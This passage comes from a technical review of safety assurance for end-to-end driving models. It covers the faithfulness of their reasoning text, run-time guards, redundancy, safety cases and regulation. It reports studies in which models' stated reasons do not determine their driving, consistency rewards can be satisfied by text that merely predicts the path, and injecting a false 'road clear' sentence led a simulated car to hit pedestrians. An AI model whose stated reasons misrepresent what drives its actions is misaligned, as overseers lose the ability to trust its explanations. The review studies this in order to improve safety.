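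Attention weights alone would have given a more favourable impression. When the model produced the path, its middle layers gave more weight to the reasoning than to the vehicle data (21% against 18%). Only the final layer gave the reasoning less weight (19% against 27%).

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did not restore the link between the network's text and its path. However, their rewards covered only position, speed and output format, not whether the path followed the text.

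### Changing the text and removing the object

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning that four trained VLAs had produced, leaving the images unchanged. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they used a sentence from another scene, a language model's rewrite (for example, "nudge left" became "nudge right"), or a fixed template that negated the decision.

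Any rewording can disturb a network slightly. The researchers therefore measured how far each edit moved the path, $d_{\text{edit}}$, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}}-d_{\text{paraphrase}}.$$

For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision in the text moved the path by 0.64 m on average, and blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, so the rewrite had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the corresponding percentage for each edit.

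| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

(ORION's figures come from a different dataset. AutoVLA showed much the same pattern on both.)

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its meaning mattered much less. Alpamayo-R1 responded to one of the three ways of changing the decision but hardly at all to the other two, which suggests it wasn't following the meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three.

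Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behaviour are weakly coupled. Their conclusion is fair for three of the models, but blank cameras are a severe comparison. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 m, which could determine whether a car hits a pedestrian beside a parked van. The images also still showed the real scene, so a good driving model should not fully follow a false sentence.

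In the second experiment, the researchers removed the object that the model's reasoning had picked out, then had the model produce new text and a new path, using AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is good evidence that these references depend on the images. The path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, its text changed to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

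They also checked whether the path matched the unedited text in scenes where the text specified left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the mismatch, because the test uses only the path's endpoint. NVIDIA's list of driving decisions includes brief nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its lane. A car could nudge left as stated and, by the end of a six-second path, be back in the middle of its lane or, in a bend, to the right of its initial line of travel. A team would need to compare the whole path with the stated manoeuvre to know how often the two conflict.

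### Meaningless text and false reassurance

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests on ORION and the two Alpamayo models driving in CARLA. To check their method, they replaced each model's text with an exact copy, and the planned paths did not change.

ORION's text agreed well with its driving. On the approach to hazards and signals, the stated intention matched the planned change of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance. The text also influenced the planned path, but not through its meaning. When the researchers took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it when the road was empty, it shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 m over three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% and 0.429 m), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice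 the effect, at 0.846 m.

By contrast, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 slow down on the empty road. After 5.9 seconds, it was 20.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been, or 14.9 m behind when the text was about a pedestrian. Yet by the researchers' measure, its text and driving often disagreed, partly because the text continued to call for braking after Alpamayo had slowed to a crawl.

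The researchers then placed real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped when the model used its own text. With the false statement, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

Four trials per case is a small sample. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulator images probably made the model rely more on text than it would on the road. Even so, the result matters for a SOTIF analysis because, if text affects how the car drives, a false sentence can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The images may be too weak to correct that sentence when, for example, a pedestrian beside a van is only partly visible.

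### Differences between models and their training

The studies agree that VLAs can drive well while the meaning of their text has little effect on their driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) adds to this evidence by showing that texts prescribing emergency braking, a turn or strong acceleration led to nearly identical paths in the same scene whenever the model had images or the car's past motion.

They differ on how general this is. Song and colleagues suggest that current training methods are insufficient to make planning depend on reasoning, but Alpamayo 1.5 is at least a partial counterexample. In real recordings, it responded to changed decisions more strongly and consistently than Alpamayo-R1. In CARLA, Alpamayo-R1's response was three to five times weaker.

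Reinforcement learning may well have strengthened the link, but nobody has isolated its effect in this comparison. Manalu and colleagues describe this extra training as the only difference between the two models, and the R1 version they tested had not received it. Nguyen and colleagues, however, note that version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

### Reasons taken from a rule-based planner

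Most reasoning labels come from a person or a language model that infers from a recording why the driver acted. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead run three rule-based planners in simulation and record the rules, candidate manoeuvres and safety checks that led to each path. They convert this record into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. They then train a VLA based on Qwen3.5-4B to produce both the text and the path.

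| Training text | Average error, 3 cameras | Miss rate, 3 cameras | Average error, 8 cameras | Miss rate, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The errors are measured over the first three seconds of the path, and the miss rate is the share of paths whose error exceeded a set threshold. Reasoning text brought no such gain in DriveMind. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the source of the reasons may also partly explain the difference, because the planner's record describes exactly how it chose the path that the network has to copy.

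Gao and colleagues argue that this makes reasoning and motion "structurally coupled". They are coupled in the labels, but may not be in the trained network. Suppose the planner brakes because the gap to the car ahead is 8 m and its rule requires 12 m. The VLA learns to output "gap too small" and a braking path. It could learn to produce both whenever it sees the brake lights of the car ahead, without estimating the gap. Its text would then give the planner's reason for braking instead of the VLA's.

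Learning to produce reasons can improve a network's internal features even if the path never depends on the text, so better paths don't show that it does. Gao and colleagues measured path error, not the effect of editing the reasoning, and tested only in open loop, against the planner's own paths. A natural next step would be to try Manalu and colleagues' edits on this model.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

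NVIDIA first improved the labels by creating "Chain of Causation" labels, short texts that link a driving decision to its causes. Annotators list the relevant objects and signals from the two seconds before the decision, so the stated causes cannot include later events. They then choose the decision from a fixed list and write the text. Models such as GPT-5 produce most of the labels by a similar procedure, and people produce or check about a tenth.

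Reinforcement learning then applies three rewards. The first scores the quality of the path. The second is a grade from 0 to 5 that a large reasoning model gives the text after comparing it with the label. The third measures consistency between the text and the path. Software converts the path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and awards 1 if they match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this training raised consistency by 37% and reasoning quality by 45%.

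The consistency reward checks only the manoeuvre, so "brake for the pedestrian" and "brake for the red light" would earn the same reward for the same braking path. The grading model checks the reason against a label that describes why a human driver probably braked. The VLA therefore learns to give the reason a person would find correct, which may differ from what determined its own path.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues at Stanford, NVIDIA and elsewhere, 2026) used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. This is consistent with some of the improvement bypassing the reasoning text, but doesn't prove that it did.

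A trained critic called Pinocchio checks whether the text fits the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the path fits the decision and its justification. Using the critic as a reward raised the paper's faithfulness score by 4% over training that rewarded only agreement between text and action. On artificially edited images of rare situations, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. These results are promising, but the faithfulness score still measures consistency.

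### Why agreement is weaker than dependence

Suppose the images alone determine both the text and the path. Whenever a pedestrian is visible, the text contains "brake" and the path slows down. The two agree in every scene, yet replacing "brake" with "continue" would change nothing. To detect this, a tester has to set the text directly and compare

$$p(a\mid \mathrm{do}(z=\text{brake}),\,o)\quad\text{with}\quad p(a\mid \mathrm{do}(z=\text{continue}),\,o).$$

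If the two distributions are the same, the path doesn't depend on that decision in the text, even if the path and the text often agree. ORION comes close to this case, because its path often agrees with the text but responds little to the text's meaning.

A network can get the same consistency reward either by making its path follow the text or by making the text predict a path it would have chosen anyway.

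Foutter and colleagues prove a more general version of this point, that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Under their strict definition, a faithful model's path depends on the observations only through the text. Such a model would pass every consistency check if the checks were perfect, but so could a model that bypasses its text.

Their definition is too strict to use as an acceptance test. "Slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't specify the curve of the road or the distance to the kerb, so the model also needs the images to plan a usable path. A more practical requirement is that changing the stated decision changes the corresponding part of the path, and that removing the stated cause changes both the decision and that part of the path.

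### What an assessor can infer from a stated reason

In the van example, a stated reason could help locate the delay, as an internal feature for pedestrians could. If "slow down for the pedestrian" appears half a second before the planned path starts to slow, and removing the pedestrian from the images also removes the sentence, the delay probably arose after detection. This doesn't show that the pedestrian caused the braking, so the assessor also needs to check whether removing the pedestrian changes the path.

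If the text doesn't mention an object, that is only weak evidence that the model ignored it, because the text may leave out something that the path takes into account. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 m ahead in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian in only 25% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 76%. About 17% to 19% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts in these scenes also included something that wasn't there, so a mention doesn't prove that an object exists.

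The text is also unlikely to identify the triggering condition. NVIDIA's labelling rules give the immediate cause of an action priority over background conditions, so a model trained on labels that follow them would tend to mention a pedestrian but not the low sun that made the pedestrian hard to see. If glare hid the pedestrian completely, the model might output "keep speed because the road is clear" while the car drove towards the pedestrian. That explanation would match the planned path and might accurately describe why the model chose it.

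Stated reasons can still help a team choose what to test next under clause 7. A disagreement between text and path is also worth investigating, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to detect one while the car drives. This is hard partly because the text describes actions relative to things in the scene, such as passing a parked van, while the path is a list of coordinates.

For a stated reason to count as evidence under clause 10, a team would have to run both kinds of intervention on a random sample of the scenes it wants to group. If changing the decision and removing the pedestrian both changed the braking as expected, the team could claim that the text is a reasonable guide to why the car brakes in such scenes. The claim would apply only to the version tested, since Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share an architecture but their paths respond very differently to their text.

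## Changing the system: retraining, restrictions and run-time guards

When a test shows that a car brakes late for a pedestrian behind a van, the developer applies clause 8 of ISO 21448. Betschinske and colleagues summarise its remedies as improving components, restricting the function, or taking other appropriate measures, such as handing control to a driver. The developer then adds the change to the specification and repeats the process from clause 5.

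### Three remedies for late braking

A team could modify the system by fitting a camera that handles glare better, or by retraining the network with added recordings of drivers who slow down beside parked vans. The right choice depends on the cause, since a better camera won't help much if the network learned from dazzled drivers to react late.

A restriction requires less knowledge of the cause. Simple software could use the time, the place and the car's heading to work out when the sun is low and ahead, and limit the car to 25 km/h at those times. If a pedestrian then steps out 5 m away and the model still brakes half a second late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h instead of 40. But the restriction covers only the trigger that the team has identified, so it doesn't help if the network also reacts late in the glare of headlights. A slow car may also provoke risky overtaking,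 which the team has to assess under clause 6.

The system has to hand over authority early. At 40 km/h, a pedestrian 10 m ahead is 0.9 seconds away, so a level 3 car would have to ask the driver to take over before entering the street. The driver would then face the same low sun. An empty robotaxi has nobody to hand over to and would have to take another street or stop somewhere safe.

### Why retraining affects every scene

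Because the same weights in a single network can influence every scene, retraining it to fix one scene can change its behaviour in others.

Suppose one small training step increases the braking $b$ in a glare scene $x_1$. To a first approximation, the same step changes the braking in another scene $x_2$ by

$$\Delta b(x_2)=\Delta b(x_1)\,\frac{\nabla b(x_1)\cdot\nabla b(x_2)}{\lVert\nabla b(x_1)\rVert^2},$$

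where $\nabla b(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the braking in scene $x$. If the fraction is 0.1 and the team adds 3 m/s² of braking in the glare scene, the car brakes 0.3 m/s² harder in the other one, which hardly matters. If the fraction is 0.8 for the bright exit of an empty tunnel, the car brakes at 2.4 m/s² there for no reason. Real training takes many steps, and engineers include old scenes to keep the network's behaviour in them stable. They can't do this for scenes they don't have.

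Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can shift its behaviour significantly. There are few published figures on how often retraining makes an end-to-end model fail scenarios it had passed, so each developer has to measure this by comparing the old and new versions scenario by scenario. The overall pass rate can rise even when the update causes new failures. If the old version passes 950 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 960, the update may have fixed 30 and broken 20.

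### Which evidence survives an update

| Evidence | After retraining on unchanged hardware |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and acceptance criteria | Still valid if the function is the same |
| Tests of cameras, brakes and steering | Still valid |
| How often pedestrians step out | Mostly valid if the car drives in similar places |
| Recordings of earlier drives | Still usable as test inputs |
| Passed scenarios, calculated bounds and explanations | Valid only for the old version |
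| Distance driven without an event | Valid only for the old version |

Replaying recordings through new software is common in the industry. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it removes the need for a separate field test after each software change during development, if the team has validated the replay and the hardware stays the same. A change in camera resolution, camera position or vehicle vibration can invalidate the recordings. Replay is also open-loop, so the recorded scene does not respond to the new software's driving decisions.

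The event-free distance is the hardest evidence to replace after a model changes. Sharma, Tideman and colleagues, in *Nvidia Halos Safety Evaluation Framework Tech Brief*, put the failure rate that developers have to demonstrate at around one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours, more than any fleet can drive before production. Developers can also retrain too often to drive 30 million km with each model. 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, says that the start-up Turing develops and tests more than 200 models a month.

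Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests on the new version, recovers part of the loss. If a team randomly draws 10,000 scenes that the old version passed, and the new version passes them all, the team can be 95% confident that the update broke fewer than 0.03% of such scenes. If each scene represents one kilometre of driving, this rules out more than one new failure per 3,300 km, a much weaker bound than one per 10 million km. Regression tests can therefore find frequent new failures but cannot restore an earlier claim about rare events.

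The team can reuse more of its earlier evidence if it has split the hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response. The estimate of how often pedestrians step out still applies, so the team has to repeat only the staged encounters, of which there are about 450. It should also hold back some scenes for testing the chosen version, because a version chosen from 200 using the same 10,000 scenes may do well on those scenes partly by luck.

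### DriveSafer: fewer failures, mostly at the edge of the road

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, changed both the training of a model and the way it chooses a path while driving. They started with DiffusionDrive, which takes camera and lidar data and refines a few typical paths in two steps. To its original training loss they added three penalties:

$$L=L_{\text{base}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{road}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{distance}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{comfort}}.$$

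These penalise leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users, and sudden changes of motion. The second measure is software that runs while the car drives. It takes the model's preferred path and creates alternatives that differ by 5% in heading or speed, or by less than a metre sideways. It adds the model's second and third choices, scores all the paths against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

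Sural and Rajkumar define a catastrophic failure as a score of zero on NAVSIM, which a path receives for colliding, leaving the drivable area or going the wrong way. The method cut such failures from 653 to 340 of 12,146 scenes, or by 48%. Paths that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154. By subtraction, other failures fell only from 205 to 186. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The method is therefore much better at keeping the car on the road than at preventing collisions. It also needs an accurate map and the car's position to within a fraction of a lane.

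The published totals don't show whether the changes caused new failures. Sural and Rajkumar report that 313 scenes rose from zero to a positive score, which exactly matches the drop in zero-scoring scenes from 653 to 340. If they counted the 313 scene by scene, no scene newly fell to zero, but if they subtracted the totals, the 340 could include new failures.

On the street with the van, a 5% reduction would slow the car from 40 to 38 km/h. The software could choose 25 km/h only if one of the model's other paths were that slow. Even then, it would have no safety reason to choose that path until it detected the pedestrian.

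### How a run-time guard corrects a command

A run-time guard leaves the model alone and checks its output while the car drives. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built one for TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a model from the project that produced LEAD. The guard works in three steps:

1. It reads TFv6's detected objects, its map of the surroundings and its planned waypoints, together with radar returns.
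2. It applies five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering.
3. If the model's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies every rule.

For a pedestrian at distance $d$, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop, $v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2ad}$, where $a$ is the assumed braking. It then limits the command $u$, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle):

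$$u\le\frac{v_{\text{stop}}-v}{v_c}.$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed and $v_c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the guard reacts. With $a=5$ m/s² and $v_c=5$ m/s, the limit is −0.55 for a car travelling at 40 km/h with a pedestrian 7 m ahead. If the model outputs 20% throttle and a little left steering, the guard replaces the throttle with 55% braking and leaves the steering unchanged.

The researchers used the same weights with and without the guard, taking the results for TFv6 alone on Fail2Drive from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

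| Routes | Success, TFv6 alone | Success, with guard | Driving score, TFv6 alone | Driving score, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Fail2Drive, altered | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

On the altered routes, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score hardly changed because it penalises both crashes and delays. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reasonably argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome.

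They also describe the guard as inactive when the model is right, but failures on Bench2Drive rose from 1.0% to 5.2% of routes. Many of the guard's interventions there must therefore have been needless, and a car that stops in a live lane can cause a collision.

The guard depends heavily on what TFv6 perceives. If glare hides a pedestrian from the network's cameras, the guard can rely only on radar. In two of the paper's examples, radar revealed an obstacle that the network had missed. The guard also helps when the network detects an obstacle but doesn't act on it, as happened with TransFuser++ at the blocked road in *Fail2Drive*. A readable output can therefore be useful to a guard even if the model's planned path doesn't depend on it.

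### Argus: a second driver with its own view

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives the guard its own perception network and a rule-based driver. The network, BEVFormer, builds a map of the surroundings from the cameras. A monitor predicts everyone's motion three seconds ahead and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. After enough warnings, the rule-based driver takes over, plans a route around obstacles and keeps a safe distance. Control returns to the model after a series of checks without a warning.

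The researchers tested Argus with three end-to-end models, once with BEVFormer and once with perfect scene data from the simulator. The table gives the Bench2Drive results.

| Model | Success alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect data | Collisions per km alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
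| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Across this and a second benchmark, Argus prevented 64% of violations, including stalls. In one scene, a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle at night. The car driven by UniAD hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h without Argus but stopped in time with it. This result is encouraging, but a car braking fully from 18 km/h stops in only 1.6 m, compared with 7.7 m from 40 km/h.

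Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. By this measure, Argus took over before 94% of violations, but 36% of its takeovers were needless. Perfect scene data improved these figures only to 97% and 31%. More caution would make needless takeovers more common. In a ten-route test with UniAD, acting on a single warning caught every violation, but 70% of takeovers were needless. Requiring eight warnings in ten checks reduced that share to 40% but missed half the violations.

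Many collisions remained even with perfect data, so better perception alone would not have prevented them. Anticipating a collision is evidently easier than avoiding it. The rule-based driver's settings also need work before it could drive a real car. They include a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver, so the claimed guarantee against rear-end collisions would not hold on a road. The monitor took about 0.37 seconds per check on the researchers' computers. A simulator can pause for the calculation, but a real car at 40 km/h would travel 16 m in the 1.5 seconds needed for four checks.

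### Two stacks and an arbiter

NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems, or stacks, side by side. According to 日経ビジネス電子版, the company's Matt Cragun told the September 2026 summit that a classical stack and a reasoning stack each generate a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time.

NVIDIA's product page for its DRIVE AV software confirms the two stacks, "a safety-certified perception and planning stack" and an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, on the company's blog, Kani writes that the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design and that the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Neither page describes the arbiter. NVIDIA's newer *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is less specific, referring to "independent safety checks", which need not mean a second stack.

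Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described the choice between stacks differently in January 2026, saying that an evaluator falls back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when it is not very confident (TechInformed, 2026). The difference matters for safety because a network that has missed a pedestrian may still assign high confidence to a clear road. An arbiter that relied on that confidence would keep the network's path, whereas one that checked the path against the classical stack's list of objects could reject it.

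If an arbiter always chose the path that brakes harder, the car would brake needlessly whenever either stack did. If each stack brakes needlessly in one of 1,000 cases, and the two rarely do so in the same case, the car would brake needlessly in about two of every 1,000. The rule also doesn't determine which path to choose when one stack brakes and the other steers around the obstacle.

### When both channels fail together

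Suppose that each of two channels fails to respond to a pedestrian once in 1,000 cases, and that the car is safe if either one responds. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. With a failure probability $p$ per channel, the joint probability is

$$P=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

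For $p=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is $0.0001+0.00000081$, or about one in 10,000. Sharing a tenth of their failures makes the channels about 100 times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. Even if they share only one failure in 1,000, the joint probability doubles to two in a million.

Annex C of ISO 21448 allows developers to use redundancy to reduce testing. Betschinske and colleagues stress that this requires analysing whether the redundant channels are independent, including whether they share functional deficiencies. They add that a fully independent channel for a whole function, such as emergency braking, is usually neither affordable nor desirable, so the approach mostly suits parts of a function.

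Random testing alone is an inefficient way to establish that two channels fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 failures of one channel coincide with a failure of the other, a team needs about 3,000 failures of the first channel. At one failure per 1,000 cases, that takes about 3 million cases, the same number needed to demonstrate a joint failure rate of one in a million directly. Reducing the number of test cases requires engineering evidence of independence, such as separate sensors and separate training data.

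The TFv6 guard shares most of its perception with the model, and many of their failures will therefore coincide. Argus has a separate perception network but also uses camera images, so low sun could affect both Argus and the model. A classical stack with its own radar or lidar would be less vulnerable to glare. No second channel can detect a pedestrian whom the van hides from every sensor.

### What the guard has to prove

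If a guard has its own perception, a team can test its detector and its rules separately, as it would test sensing and planning in a modular car. If the guard takes no signals from the driving model, these test results still hold after the developer retrains the model. Results for the TFv6 guard may not, because retraining could change the objects and maps that it reads.

If the system has a run-time guard, the team also has to treat needless braking and badly timed takeovers by the guard as hazardous behaviours, and test the handover from the driving model to the guard and back.

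The model still has to drive well enough that it rarely needs the guard. If the acceptance criterion allows one case of late braking per 10 million km and the guard corrects 99% of the model's cases of late braking, the model may brake late once per 100,000 km. The distance each new version must drive without braking late then falls from 30 million km to 300,000 km, which a hundred test cars could cover in 3,000 km each. With a guard that corrects only half the cases, close to the reduction in collisions that Argus achieved on Bench2Drive, each version would still need 15 million km. The guard's correction rate also has to be measured on cases in which the model has already failed, since these may be the hardest ones for the guard too.

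The model must also choose a safe speed before a hazard is visible, unless the team writes a rule for it. Such a rule could limit the car to a speed from which it can stop before the nearest place where someone might emerge. If the edge of the van is 3 m ahead, braking at 8 m/s² gives a limit of 25 km/h, ignoring delays. The guard would need to recognise only the van and the area behind it, not the pedestrian, but it would slow the car beside every parked van, even when no one was there.

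## Release, official approval and monitoring on the road

Clause 12 begins when testing is complete. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the developer reviews the results of all earlier SOTIF activities and argues that the car has achieved SOTIF. That argument is the basis for recommending release. Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring cars in use, including checking whether the residual risk estimate made at release was accurate. The UN's new rules for automated driving also centre on a safety case, so an authority may examine much the same argument before approving a car.

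### A safety case for an end-to-end model

A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones that a team can support with evidence. For a robotaxi with an end-to-end driving model and a run-time guard, the broad claim might be that functional insufficiencies pose no unreasonable risk on the streets of one city. Here is a sketch of the smaller claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Step beyond the evidence |
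|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has found the hazardous behaviours and set suitable acceptance criteria | Hazard analysis, accident statistics | Judgement that the list is complete |
| 2. The car behaves acceptably in known hazardous scenarios as tested | Closed-loop and track tests | From simulator or track to road |
| 3. It also behaves acceptably in untested variations of those scenarios | Altered scenes, calculated bounds, edited images | Generalisation from tests |
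| 4. Unknown scenarios add little enough risk | Event-free distance, staged encounters | From test driving to future driving |
| 5. The guard corrects enough of the model's failures | Guard tests on cases where the model failed | From those failures to future ones |
| 6. Monitoring will reveal a mistake in the other claims early enough | Recorded data, a reporting process | From reported events to unreported ones |

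Claim 3 depends most directly on generalisation from tests. In the example of the street with a van at low sun, the evidence for claim 2 might be 1,000 successful runs with a white van. Claim 3 extends that result to a grey van, a shorter pedestrian and a slightly lower sun. For an end-to-end model, justifying this extension requires evidence that the network responded to the pedestrian in the tested scenes, which is hard to get.

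A written safety case can claim more than its tests support, and this is easy to miss. A team might write that the car "handles pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles" and cite 1,000 runs that all used the same parked vehicle. A reviewer can find the gap by listing scenes that fit the claim but were not tested.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* argues that a disturbance can take uncountably many forms, so unexpected conditions still disrupt decisions that a statistical safety case assumes its tests have covered. This is a strong objection to claim 3, which applies to every variation. It is a weaker objection to claim 4, which needs only an average over representative driving and so allows some variations to fail if they are rare enough. But a team that relies on claim 4 alone has to drive the full event-free distance.

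*When and How Severely* sets out a small part of such an argument for a driving VLA. The goal is for the planner's behaviour to stay within specified limits in each scenario when the sensor data are noisy. A scenario passes if it meets both its own noise limit and the paper's cap on severe changes in behaviour. The argument lists its assumptions and gives a 95% confidence interval for each noise limit, so a reviewer can check the numbers. But it covers only six scenarios and gives no noise limit for a seventh.

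*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) uses SimLingo to develop reusable outlines, called patterns, for these arguments. A team that uses a pattern does not have to design the structure again but still has to supply the evidence. Claim 3 would be badly supported for SimLingo, because its success rate fell sharply on the altered routes of *Fail2Drive*.

There is also no accepted threshold for the number of scenarios a team must test, so two competent reviewers could look at the same altered scenes and reach opposite recommendations. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds ISO 21448 and related standards difficult to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

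### Clause 13: checking the estimate in use

Suppose a developer releases a fleet after estimating that it will have one late-braking event per 10 million km. If the estimate is right, the fleet should have about three events in the first 30 million km. The chance of seven or more is only about 3%, so seven is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if the true rate is twice the estimate, the fleet has only a 39% chance of reaching seven. Over 120 million km, an alarm at 19 events would have a similar false-alarm rate and an 87% chance of detecting the doubled rate.

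Developers can get earlier warnings from near misses and risky behaviour. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation, the European Commission tested two such indicators on SHRP2, a human driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to a possible collision scored 0.832, where the score is the probability that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving.

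Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when crashes are rare. If it flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, it produces about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it flags. Such an indicator is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for picking out individual incidents. For example, it can show whether the cars follow more closely after an update.

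Monitoring is hardest when the model does not respond to a hazard at all. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian leaves a record of hard braking. If the model misses the pedestrian and the pedestrian jumps back in time, the car continues at a steady speed, and its record of speed and braking looks the same as on an empty street. The developer could learn of the event only from another source, such as a guard system with its own sensors, a complaint, or a second network that examines stored video.

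A network retrained to fix a problem found in monitoring is a new system version. According to a document on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field. Each retrained version needs new verification, validation and assessment, and the manufacturer must distribute it under the UN's rules for software updates.

ISO is at an early stage of revising the standard. Its project page lists the second edition as a working draft that will replace the 2022 edition (ISO, 2026). A study of the draft began on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope refers to "complex sensors and processing algorithms" and does not mention end-to-end models separately.

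### What authorities require

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, according to the passage quoted by Putze and colleagues. This requirement does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to follow the standard. Germany's regulation on autonomous driving functions is more closely tied to ISO 21448, because it requires a state-of-the-art safety assessment and, according to Putze and colleagues, treats compliance with the standard as sufficient.

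The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185, which belong to different treaties. Under the treaty for GTR 26, each country starts its own process to bring all or part of the text into national law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Members of the treaty for Regulation 185 recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

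UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. The formal notice for Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026) gives a later date. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore about the end of January 2027.

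| Rule | Systems covered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Already in use |
| GTR 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted; national processes follow |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving at levels 3 to 5 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 (China) | Automated driving at levels 3 and 4 | Published; applies to new types from 1 July 2027 |

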